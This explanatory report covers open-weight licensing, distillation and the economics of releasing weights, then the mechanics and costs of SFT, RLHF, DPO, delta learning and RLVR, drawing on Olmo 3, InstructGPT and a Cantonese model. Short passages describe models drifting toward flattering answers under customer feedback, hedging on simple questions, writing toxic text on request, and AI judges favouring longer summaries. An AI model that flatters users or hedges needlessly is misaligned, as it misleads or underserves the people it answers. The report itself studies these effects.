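A developer may be allowed to tune a base model but not to use the training examples it wants. Much post-training data comes from teacher models, and training on another model's answers is known as distillation. Companies that sell access to closed models restrict distillation in their terms of service. A start-up that tunes its assistant on answers from one of these services may breach its contract with the provider, even if its base model was released under the MIT licence.

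Open teacher models avoid this problem. The Olmo team could download QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, run them on its own machines and publish the reasoning they produced. But under a custom licence like K3's, a lawyer could argue either way about whether a model trained on K3's answers counts as a derivative work.

The restrictions on closed models are hard to enforce. Willison (2026), in *111 posts tagged “ai-in-china”*, describes an investigation by Matt Lenhard into resellers, mostly in China, who offer cheap access to closed models by pooling accounts. Some accounts rely on abused free trials or stolen credit cards, and some buyers collect answers for distillation. The terms therefore probably restrain developers who read contracts and publish their methods, such as universities and public bodies, much more than companies willing to buy answers from a reseller.

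The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whose proposal Willison quotes, wants the United States to ban terms that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. He considers distillation "nearly impossible" to stop, since it only involves sending questions to a service. He also thinks the companies are hypocritical to forbid it when they trained on other people's work without a licence. In return, the law would protect the companies by declaring that collecting training data is fair use. The companies' best reply is probably that a competitor who can copy a model's skills through its answers avoids part of the cost of developing them. If that happened often enough, fewer companies would pay for the original work.

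### Why companies give weights away

A company that publishes weights gives up some potential access fees and helps its rivals. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, modeled the economics of this choice and fitted the model to data from Hugging Face and the developers' documentation. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. In their account, the company recovers the rest later, because it learns from the applications and tuned versions that other developers build, and so improves its next model and attracts more users.

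The estimate depends on the strong assumption that each company chose the most profitable option. Jamison and Yu set the costs of openness so that their model reproduces what companies actually did, then use this assumption to infer the value of the later gains. If a company released its weights to please a government or build a reputation among researchers, their method would attribute the release to expected profit from better future models.

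Chinese developers have a further reason to release open weights. American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips, and Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that open weights let foreign hosting companies serve the model on their own hardware. Seven providers offered K3 on its release, which fits this explanation. The K3 licence fits it too, because it lets Moonshot ask the larger hosts for an agreement, and perhaps for payment, while ordinary users pay Moonshot nothing.

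Nvidia has a different interest, because it sells the chips. It publishes its own Nemotron models and has invested heavily in open-weight companies, including Poolside, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, which released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. Nvidia's support matters because other investors have been reluctant. Many doubt that a company can earn enough from a free model, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Joe Floyd, an early investor in Arcee, said some investors had told him that Arcee's success would hurt their stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI.

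### Why they might stop

Jamison and Yu cite research by Habibi suggesting that companies have less reason to release a model the closer it is to the best models. A company with one of the best models can charge for it, so it gives up more revenue by releasing it. Releases in 2026 fit this argument only partly. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 Max closed in May but published the weights of its successor, Qwen 3.8 Max, two months later. In October, Moonshot promised to release Kimi K3.1 Pro, though Habibi's argument implies that it should have been among the companies least willing to do so. The model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined measure of ability, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

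Politics may explain part of this. Thompson's theory is that Alibaba changed course because of a speech in which China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for more open source and sharing. If Thompson is right, the supply of free Chinese models depends partly on a policy that Beijing could reverse. Washington also has influence, and Mozilla reports that American policymakers debated a ban related to open models during the summer but decided against it.

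Safety could become the stronger reason to withhold weights. Anthropic's security researchers tested models on 100 tasks that involved attacking software. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2. Anthropic competes with open models, and the two-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview means little on so few tasks, but the improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is harder to dismiss. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 in November, it offered the model only through its own service and said it would publish the weights after "safety hardening".

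If more developers adopt that condition, base models may be the first models they stop releasing. A developer can train an assistant to refuse dangerous requests before publishing the weights, but a base model has not been trained to refuse anything. To make one safer, the developer would have to remove dangerous material from the pre-training text, and decide what to remove before the most expensive stage of training begins.

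## How does preference tuning change a base model?

Given a dangerous request, a base model may answer it, ignore it or write more requests like it. Developers who want one of these outcomes reliably have to train the model for it. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three steps. First, people write good answers for the model to imitate. Then they rank answers the model has written. Finally, developers train the model to produce answers that people would rank highly.

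### Imitating good answers

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt *x* and a good response made up of the tokens *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, it minimises

−Σ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token. This is the pre-training loss with one change: the sum covers only the response, so the model learns to answer prompts and not to write them.

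OpenAI's examples covered about 13,000 prompts. Some came from customers trying out earlier models on its website. Contractors wrote the other prompts and all the answers. OpenAI trained the model on these examples for 16 passes. After the first pass, the model's loss on examples it had not seen began to rise, which is normally a reason to stop training. But raters preferred its answers after more passes.

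The kind of example matters too. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to the two resulting models' answers 78% and 79% of the time. The public collections contained mostly tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and short factual questions, while about 57% of customers' requests were for brainstorming or open-ended writing.

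Imitation is limited because the loss treats every word of the example as correct and contains no information about worse answers. Examples are also hard to write. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, notes that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

For the second step, OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. The company collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

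To learn from such pairs, researchers usually assume that every response has a hidden score, *R*(*x*, *y*), and that people tend to choose the response with the higher one. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, makes this exact. The probability that a person prefers response *a* to response *b* is

P(*a* over *b*) = exp *R*(*x*, *a*) / [exp *R*(*x*, *a*) + exp *R*(*x*, *b*)] = σ(*R*(*x*, *a*) − *R*(*x*, *b*)),

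where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%.

The reward model that estimates these scores is itself a language model, with a final layer that outputs a single number instead of a prediction for the next token. If people chose *a* over *b*, its loss on that pair is

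−log σ(*R*(*x*, *a*) − *R*(*x*, *b*)).

Training therefore raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the scores have no natural zero. OpenAI shifted them so that the answers written by contractors scored zero on average.

The Bradley–Terry model puts all responses to a prompt on one scale, which hides disagreement. If half the raters want a short answer and half want a long one, both answers get the same score, as they would if nobody cared about length. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Reward models predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor could, with 72% accuracy for contractors whose rankings they had trained on and 70% for others.

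### Raising the reward without going too far

The third step needs no further human judgements. The model writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

The reward model has learned only from the kind of answers that the fine-tuned model writes, so its scores become unreliable for very different text. A model that trained on the score alone could drift towards strange answers that happen to score well. The RLHF objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀:

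maximise E[*R*(*x*, *y*)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀).

E is the average over prompts and the answers the model writes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)] over the same answers. It is zero if the two models are identical, and grows as the new model favours answers the old one would rarely have given. β sets how much reward the model must gain to justify a given change.

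In tests on customers' prompts, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. When GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, 21% of the InstructGPT models' answers included information that was not in the text, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

A larger β did not eliminate the loss of skill on some public language tests. Continuing some ordinary pre-training, in which the model predicts web text, during the reinforcement learning helped more. This removed much of the loss, though the model still did worse on translation and some reading tests.

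### Deriving DPO

PPO is hard for a small team to use because the developer has to train a separate reward model, generate new answers throughout training and adjust a process that Rafailov and colleagues call complex and often unstable. They derived, in four steps, a simple loss on the recorded pairs that optimizes the same objective.

1. For any given reward, the model that maximises the RLHF objective is

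   π\*(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*R*(*x*, *y*) / β) / Z(*x*).

π\* multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(*x*), the sum of these products over every possible response, so that the probabilities add up to one. The objective for a prompt equals β log Z(*x*) − β · D(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero when π = π\*, so no other model does better.

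2. Nobody can calculate Z(*x*), since that would mean scoring every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best model:

   *R*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π\*(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)] + β log Z(*x*).

3. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with Z(*x*) is the same for both responses, so it cancels.

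4. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can calculate. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π\* gives the DPO loss for a pair in which people chose *a* over *b*:

   −log σ( β log[π(*a* | *x*) / π₀(*a* | *x*)] − β log[π(*b* | *x*) / π₀(*b* | *x*)] ).

This loss is the same as the reward model's, except that β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities replaces the score. The language model therefore serves as its own reward model, and training doesn't require generating new answers.

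The effect of β is easiest to see in the first step. If one response has a reward 0.1 higher than another, a β of 0.1 multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 2.7, while a β of 0.5 multiplies it by only about 1.2.

DPO and PPO have the same optimum in theory, but not necessarily in practice. DPO learns only from the responses in its dataset, while PPO generates new ones during training and scores them with the reward model.

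### One pair, worked through

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has so far raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 nats and lowered that of the rejected response by 3, compared with the reference model π₀. A nat is one unit of the natural logarithm, so the chosen response is now about 7.4 times as likely as under π₀, and the rejected one about one twentieth as likely.

The implied rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3, which gives a margin of 0.5. The modelled probability that a person prefers the chosen response is σ(0.5), or about 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47.

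The next training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes are weighted by β × (1 − 0.62), or about 0.038, where 0.62 is the current preference probability. The weight was 0.05 at the start, when the model was identical to the reference and the preference probability was 0.5. The table shows how the weight shrinks as the preference probability of the chosen response rises.

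| Gap between the two changes | Margin | Preference probability | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 nats (wrong order) | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.062 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.050 |
| 5 nats | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.038 |
| 20 nats | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.012 |

Without this weighting, the model could degenerate, as Rafailov and colleagues found when they tried a simpler loss that pushed on every pair regardless of how well the model already ordered it.

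A weakness of the loss is that it depends only on the gap between the two changes. If the log-probability of the chosen response had fallen by 1 nat and that of the rejected one by 6, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss still 0.47. The model would then be less likely to give the chosen response, and the lost probability would have gone to responses that nobody had compared.

In the original tests, DPO did at least as well as PPO. Researchers used each method to train a model to summarise Reddit posts, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summaries better than the human ones 61% of the time, and the PPO model's 57%. These models had at most 6 billion parameters, but Ettinger and colleagues have since used DPO on a model with 32 billion.

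### Whose preferences?

The mathematics works for any set of comparisons, so the resulting behaviour depends on who or what made the choices. When paid annotators make them, other people also influence the result. Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT reflects both its roughly 40 contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the waiting list to become a customer began with OpenAI's own employees.

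Some of InstructGPT's habits reflect the instructions given to the contractors who rated its answers. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and then listed several possibilities. The researchers suspect they caused such hedging by telling contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. They had also told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, so InstructGPT wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for it. A developer who wants a model to refuse such requests has to ask raters to prefer refusals.

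Users can also supply the comparisons. One public dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, draws on Reddit forums such as AskEngineers and AskCulinary, so it reflects what the readers of each forum like in an answer. A company can also collect choices from its own customers, but they may reward an answer for being pleasant or flattering. The business that deploys the model may want something different from what its users want, and Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a business that wants people to spend as much time as possible on its platform.

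A third option is to have a language model judge the responses. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in 2022, people write down principles and a model uses them to decide which of two responses is less harmful. This suits a small organisation with clear rules, since it can write a page of principles more easily than it can hire 40 contractors. But the principles are open to interpretation, and how the model interprets them depends on its own training.

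The wording of the prompt given to an AI judge also affects which model it prefers. In a test of summaries by Rafailov and colleagues, people preferred the DPO model to the PPO model 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary covered the important points better. The second prompt reversed the human preference because GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

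The Allen Institute for AI used another model to judge answers when it tuned Llama into Tülu 3. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), several strong models answered 271,000 prompts and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen one, so Tülu 3 learned many of its preferences from GPT-4o.

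### Learning from the difference between two models

Geng and colleagues then asked whether the strong models and the judge were necessary. They began with bold headings, which are easy to count. A small Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. But using DPO to make it prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs with equal numbers of headings hardly changed it.

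The model had learned a direction, "more headings", and followed it far beyond any example in the data. Delta learning is based on the same idea, that the difference between two answers can improve a model even if neither is better than what the model already writes. But any unintended difference between chosen and rejected answers can grow in the same way. If the chosen answers in a safety dataset are slightly more apologetic, the model may become much more apologetic.

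In a realistic test, Geng and colleagues started with the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. They replaced the original preference pairs with answers from two small Alibaba models, always treating the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as chosen and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's as rejected, without checking which was better. The resulting model matched the official Tülu 3 on the average of 11 benchmarks, and generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

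In further tests, the only requirement was that the chosen answers not be much worse than the model's own. Above that threshold, the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers mattered more than the quality of the chosen answer. Geng and colleagues also proved that in logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, the difference between two teachers can usefully guide a student even if each teacher alone would mislead it. The proof helps explain the result but does not guarantee it for language models.

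Ettinger and colleagues used delta learning on a larger scale for Olmo 3 Think. For each of 200,000 prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B, with about a fiftieth of the parameters, wrote the rejected one. Preference tuning on these pairs improved the trial model, while training it to imitate the chosen responses harmed it. The team suggests that imitation failed because these responses were weaker than the examples the model had already learned from. This explains the failure only partly, since Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same tests and the Olmo model only 70.3.

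A large gap between the teachers doesn't guarantee improvement either. The two Qwen models' scores differed by 25 points on a test of following exact instructions, but Olmo's score on that test fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

Delta learning replaces a preference judgement with the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. This is usually right for mathematics and programming. It is much less safe for conduct, because a larger model isn't necessarily more honest or more willing to refuse, and a hospital or a school may want behaviour that neither model shows. Models can also pass on their habits to a model trained on their answers, so Ettinger and colleagues screened the chosen responses for mentions of other developers. They also removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values from the earlier fine-tuning data.

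### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no preference comparisons, because a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. According to Türkoğlu, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first, using rules that checked only accuracy and format. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

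Olmo 3 used a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, so training makes the successful attempts more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The Olmo team therefore discarded such groups. For the smaller model, it also removed problems that the model already solved more than 62.5% of the time.

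The team also left out the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In RLHF, that penalty guards against errors in the reward model, and a program that compares a number with the correct answer makes fewer such errors. But such a program checks only the answer, so it would give full marks to a correct solution that also contained an insult.

For that reason, RLVR complements preference tuning but can't replace it. In one run on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, supervised fine-tuning alone gave an average score of 70.1. Adding DPO raised it to 72.7, adding RLVR instead raised it to 71.9, and adding both raised it to 74.1.

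Developers often mix the two kinds of reward. About a fifth of the 105,000 prompts in Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning were general chat. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B graded the answers to these prompts, and it had also written the preferred responses in the previous stage.

### How much the choice of dataset matters

Developers who cannot collect comparisons can download public datasets of them. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five popular ones by training the same models on each with identical DPO settings. It tested eight models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and instruction-following. The table shows some of the results for two of the models. UltraMix is the researchers' own selection from all five datasets.

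| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama, programming | Llama, science questions | Qwen 2.5 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 50.1 | 57.9 | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 67.2 | 57.9 | 59.6 |
| ORPO mix | 52.1 | 64.6 | 56.9 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 61.6 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 70.7 | 45.1 | 58.1 |
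| UltraMix | 56.0 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 62.1 |

With the same method and starting model, the gain for Llama ranges from almost nothing to six points, depending on the dataset. The programming dataset improved Llama's programming most, but lowered its score on science questions by ten points. Qwen's science score did not fall when it was trained on the same data, so a developer can't assume that a dataset will affect two models the same way.

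The researchers also scored both responses in every pair with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, it scored the chosen response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. They treated many of the other pairs as errors and found that removing them helped. But the reward model's scores also reflect particular tastes, and OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Some of the removed pairs may record real differences in taste, and removing them shifts the data toward the tastes reflected in the reward model's scores.

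Djuhera and colleagues first removed doubtful pairs, keeping 170,000 with clear prompts and agreement with the reward model. For Llama, this selection barely improved on TuluDPO and made the model worse at programming and following exact instructions. The selection had lost too many ordinary requests for information. They then added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and programming, followed by 3,000 on information-seeking and reasoning. The final version is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and gave the best average for all eight models, including one built on the Swiss model Apertus, whose average rose from 44.9 to 49.6.

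This is encouraging for a small developer, because UltraMix is free and choosing comparisons carefully helped more than adding more of them. But the 14 benchmarks mostly measure skill, and none of them tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests or follows a particular organisation's rules. A developer with those aims still has to find or make suitable comparisons.

### Preferences in unfamiliar situations

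No dataset covers every situation in which people will use a model. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured what happens when a model trained on preferences from one field is used in another. The study applied supervised fine-tuning and five preference methods, including DPO, PPO and GRPO, to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B.

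They trained models in one field and tested them in another. Some models learned to summarise Reddit posts and then summarised news articles, some learned from engineers' answers and then answered cooking questions, and some learned which answers about cybercrime were safer and then responded to prompts about violence. In the first two tests, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each response with one from the dataset. These are the Llama model's win rates on summaries.

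| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Fine-tuning on Reddit summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| The same, then DPO on Reddit preferences | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| The same, then PPO on Reddit preferences | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| The same, then GRPO on Reddit preferences | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| Fine-tuning on a teacher model's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% |

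The three methods that Karouzos and colleagues compare do almost equally well on news, but DPO does much better on Reddit, the field it was trained on. Its win rate therefore falls by 32 points on news, while GRPO's falls by only four. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO specialises too much in its training field, but a developer who chose GRPO for its smaller fall would gain less than one point on news and lose 27 on Reddit. A similar test on news articles in the original DPO paper favoured DPO over PPO, by 36% to 26%.

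Training material from the new field made the greatest difference. A larger teacher model summarised the news articles, and Llama was fine-tuned to imitate the summaries. Training on only a tenth of these summaries worked just as well, with a win rate of 83.7%. When the teacher summarised Reddit posts instead, fine-tuning on those summaries gave a win rate on news of only 44%, so most of the gain came from the subject matter rather than the teacher's skill.

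The failure was subtler on cooking questions. Win rates hardly differed between models trained on the two forums, but those trained on engineers' answers treated cooking as an engineering problem. Asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one explained how the vegetables absorb fat and prevent smoke and fires. A judge told to consider what cooks expect lowered these models' scores by three or four points.

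The safety results matter most for alignment but are the hardest to interpret. The safety score is the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation service did not flag. After training with GRPO on the cybercrime preferences, Llama scored 39.5% on prompts about violence, compared with 32.9% for the base model. The researchers take results like this as evidence that learning to refuse one kind of harmful request does not carry over to another. But the same model scored only 43.9% on cybercrime prompts, so it had barely learned to refuse those either. Each preference pair recorded which of two answers was safer, and both could be unsafe.

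When trained on a teacher's responses to the violence prompts, models scored above 95% on violence and above 99% on cybercrime with most methods. DPO was an exception on Olmo. Fine-tuning on the teacher's responses had brought that model's violence score to 95.6%, but DPO on pairs from the same teacher then lowered it to 63.1%. The DPO loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, which could explain the drop, but the researchers did not establish the cause. A developer who uses DPO should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards, even if every chosen response in the data is safe.

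Training on a teacher's work also made the summaries more alike. Across 16 summaries of the same text, a measure of how much the summaries differed in meaning fell from 0.46 after ordinary fine-tuning to 0.24 after DPO, and to less than 0.1 after DPO with the teacher's summaries. Articles about food trends, a Greek island and football all got summaries that began "The article discusses". About 10% of the model's summaries followed this pattern, close to the teacher's rate, compared with about 0.2% of the human ones. GPT-5-nano judged the model's summaries one at a time and still preferred them, so a developer who looked only at win rates would not have noticed the change.

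## What does downstream alignment cost?

Preference tuning for Instruct, the version of Olmo 3 32B that answers directly, took 775 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $1,550, compared with about $2.1 million for pre-training. Reinforcement learning for Think, the reasoning version, cost more than a hundred times as much as Instruct's preference tuning. A downstream developer's computing bill therefore depends mainly on which of these methods it needs, and then on how many attempts it makes before one works.

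### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Morrison and colleagues recorded the chip time for every final run in the Olmo 3 family. These are their figures for the 32-billion-parameter model, with costs calculated at $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,050,287 | $2.1 million |
| Mid-training (two runs) | 29,058 | $58,000 |
| Training on long documents | 23,497 | $47,000 |
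| SFT on worked reasoning (two runs) | 18,070 | $36,000 |
| Instruct: SFT | 647 | $1,300 |
| Instruct: DPO | 775 | $1,550 |
| Instruct: reinforcement learning | 5,706 | $11,400 |
| Think: DPO | 661 | $1,300 |
| Think: reinforcement learning | 95,900 | $192,000 |

The first four rows, which Morrison and colleagues call the shared base because both versions start from it, add up to 1,120,912 GPU-hours. The stages specific to Instruct took 7,128 GPU-hours, or 0.6% as much, and cost about $14,000. Those specific to Think took 96,561 GPU-hours, or 8.6% as much, and cost about $193,000.

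These shares are a little too low because they exclude the fourth row, which is really post-training. The team fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning before splitting it into two versions, because this training also improved Instruct's mathematics and programming. Counting that stage as post-training raises Instruct's share to 2.3% and its cost to about $50,000. Think's share rises to 10.4% and its cost to $229,000, or $344,000 at $3 an hour.

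One of the cheapest stages may have had the largest effect on the model's behavior. After supervised fine-tuning, Instruct scored 27 points higher than Think on the safety tests. Instruct had started from the checkpoint already tuned on reasoning, so its lead apparently came from a later run that cost about $1,300.

### Why reinforcement learning costs more

Reinforcement learning is expensive mainly because the model has to write its own attempts at each problem, one token at a time. Think's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens and could reach 32,768.

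Think trained on about 18.7 billion tokens in this stage, roughly a third of 1% as many as in pre-training. But the stage took 9% as many GPU-hours as pre-training, or about 27 times as many per token. Instruct writes much shorter answers and went through fewer training steps, so it trained on only 564 million tokens and its reinforcement learning cost $11,400.

The work runs on two groups of chips, one that generates the attempts and one that updates the weights. Generating took about eight times as long as updating, so the second group sat idle about 75% of the time. At $2 an hour, about $41,000 of Think's bill went to idle chips. Adding chips to the first group would help only partly, because a few very long attempts delay the rest.

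Much of this money goes toward capability. Morrison and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved complex reasoning by 5 to 6 points over preference tuning. It also improved precise instruction following by 8 to 13 points, which matters for alignment. But a developer who is satisfied with the model's reasoning may not need to pay for the whole stage.

Before reasoning models, post-training added little to the cost of training a model, even when it included reinforcement learning. Türkoğlu gives OpenAI's figures for its largest models in petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second). GPT-3's pre-training took 3,640, InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and its reinforcement learning took 60. Post-training therefore used 1.8% as much computation as pre-training, close to the 2.3% for Olmo's Instruct. At 30% of an H100's top speed, that post-training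 would take about 5,200 GPU-hours today and cost about $10,500. The real cost would be higher, because chips rarely run that efficiently while a model is generating text.

### The experiments behind the final runs

A developer who budgets only for the final runs will probably run out of money. The next table covers post-training for both sizes of Olmo 3, including the team's trials, failures and comparisons.

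| Stage | Final runs, GPU-hours | All runs, GPU-hours | Development share | Rental for all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 21,293 | 299,635 | 92.9% | $600,000 |
| DPO | 1,947 | 67,269 | 97.1% | $135,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,412,630 | 91.8% | $2.8 million |

The Olmo 3 team used about 34 times as much computation on DPO trials as on the four final DPO runs. In total, post-training took 1.78 million GPU-hours and would cost about $3.6 million, nearly 13 times the cost of the final post-training runs. Post-training accounted for 9% of the GPU-hours in all of Olmo 3's final runs but 21% of those in the whole project.

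Development takes such a large share partly because each run is so short. The DPO trials used as much computation as about 134 average-sized runs, and a team can try that many datasets and settings only when each attempt costs about $1,000. The Allen Institute for AI was also researching training methods, so someone who only wants a working assistant can stop experimenting much earlier.

The table also leaves out the 4.9 million hours on the Frontier supercomputer used to generate training data. We can't price these hours at $2 because Frontier's AMD MI250X chips are slower than H100s, and Morrison and colleagues counted each half of a chip separately. Emissions give a better idea of the scale. Morrison and colleagues estimate that generating the data emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 647 tonnes for all the final runs, including pre-training. A downstream developer can avoid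 much of this cost by downloading the published data, if it fits their purpose.

### A small team's bill

The Olmo team could afford to search for a good recipe, but *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project with very little money for trials. The Cantonese team adapted two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, to reason and answer in Cantonese. The larger is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token.

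The table shows the chip time for each stage and the model's average score afterwards on a set of multiple-choice tests, some of them about Hong Kong. The first stage ran on TPUs, Google's AI chips, which the company lent to the team. The other stages ran on H100s.

| Stage | 8B, hours | 8B, score | 30B, hours | 30B, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training on Cantonese and related text | 103 | – | 199 | – |
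| Merging with Alibaba's assistant | 0 | 69.5 | 0 | 74.4 |
| SFT | 47 | 49.0 | 107 | 61.9 |
| DPO | 14 | 59.2 | 115 | 64.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 441 | 62.8 | 1,256 | 73.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO for both models took 283 GPU-hours, or about $570 at $2 an hour. Reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours, six times as many, and three failed attempts on the larger model raised that to 2,472, or about $4,900. In total, the post-training would have cost about $5,500 in chip rental.

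The merging stage is free because it involves only arithmetic on published weights:

new model = Cantonese base + (Qwen assistant − Qwen base).

Subtracting the original base model's weights from the assistant's isolates what Alibaba's post-training changed, and adding the difference to the Cantonese base applies the same changes. This shortcut only works if the original developer has published both the base and the assistant.

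The merged models got the best scores in the table, but they didn't reason consistently in Cantonese, as the team wanted. The 8-billion-parameter model reasoned in Simplified Chinese, and the larger one began in Cantonese and then drifted towards Mandarin wording. The team therefore ran the later stages to change this behaviour. After reinforcement learning, both models could reason in Cantonese. The larger one scored only 1.2 points below its merged version, while the smaller one was still 6.7 points below its own.

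A lack of spare computing time made mistakes hard to fix. The team removed the reasoning from a quarter of the smaller model's fine-tuning examples so that the model could still answer without reasoning first. After training, the model left the reasoning section empty in 64.5% of its answers. Rerunning that stage with better examples would have cost about $94 at rental prices, but the team relied on shared university machines and could run each stage only once, so it used DPO to correct this instead.

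DPO also made the larger model worse at following the test's instruction to reply with only a letter. The team had required every chosen response to contain a longer final answer than the rejected one. The model replied with only a letter 99% of the time after merging, 70% after supervised fine-tuning, and 10% after DPO. Some of its low score after DPO therefore reflects correct answers that the scoring software could not read.

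### Memory, LoRA and single chips

Developers also can't tell from the number of GPU-hours how many chips they will need at once. DPO on the larger Cantonese model took under four hours but needed 32 H100s, because the method keeps both the model being trained and a fixed reference copy in memory. On 16 chips, the run ran out of memory. Cheng and colleagues got the 32 on a day when availability was unusually good and never got that many again.

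Training a model takes much more memory than running it. For each parameter, a typical set-up stores the weight, the gradient that shows how to change it, and several values that help set the size of the change, about 16 bytes in all. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, not counting memory for the text it is processing, which is more than the 80 gigabytes on a standard H100 GPU.

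Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small correction to them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA replaces it with

*W* + *BA*,

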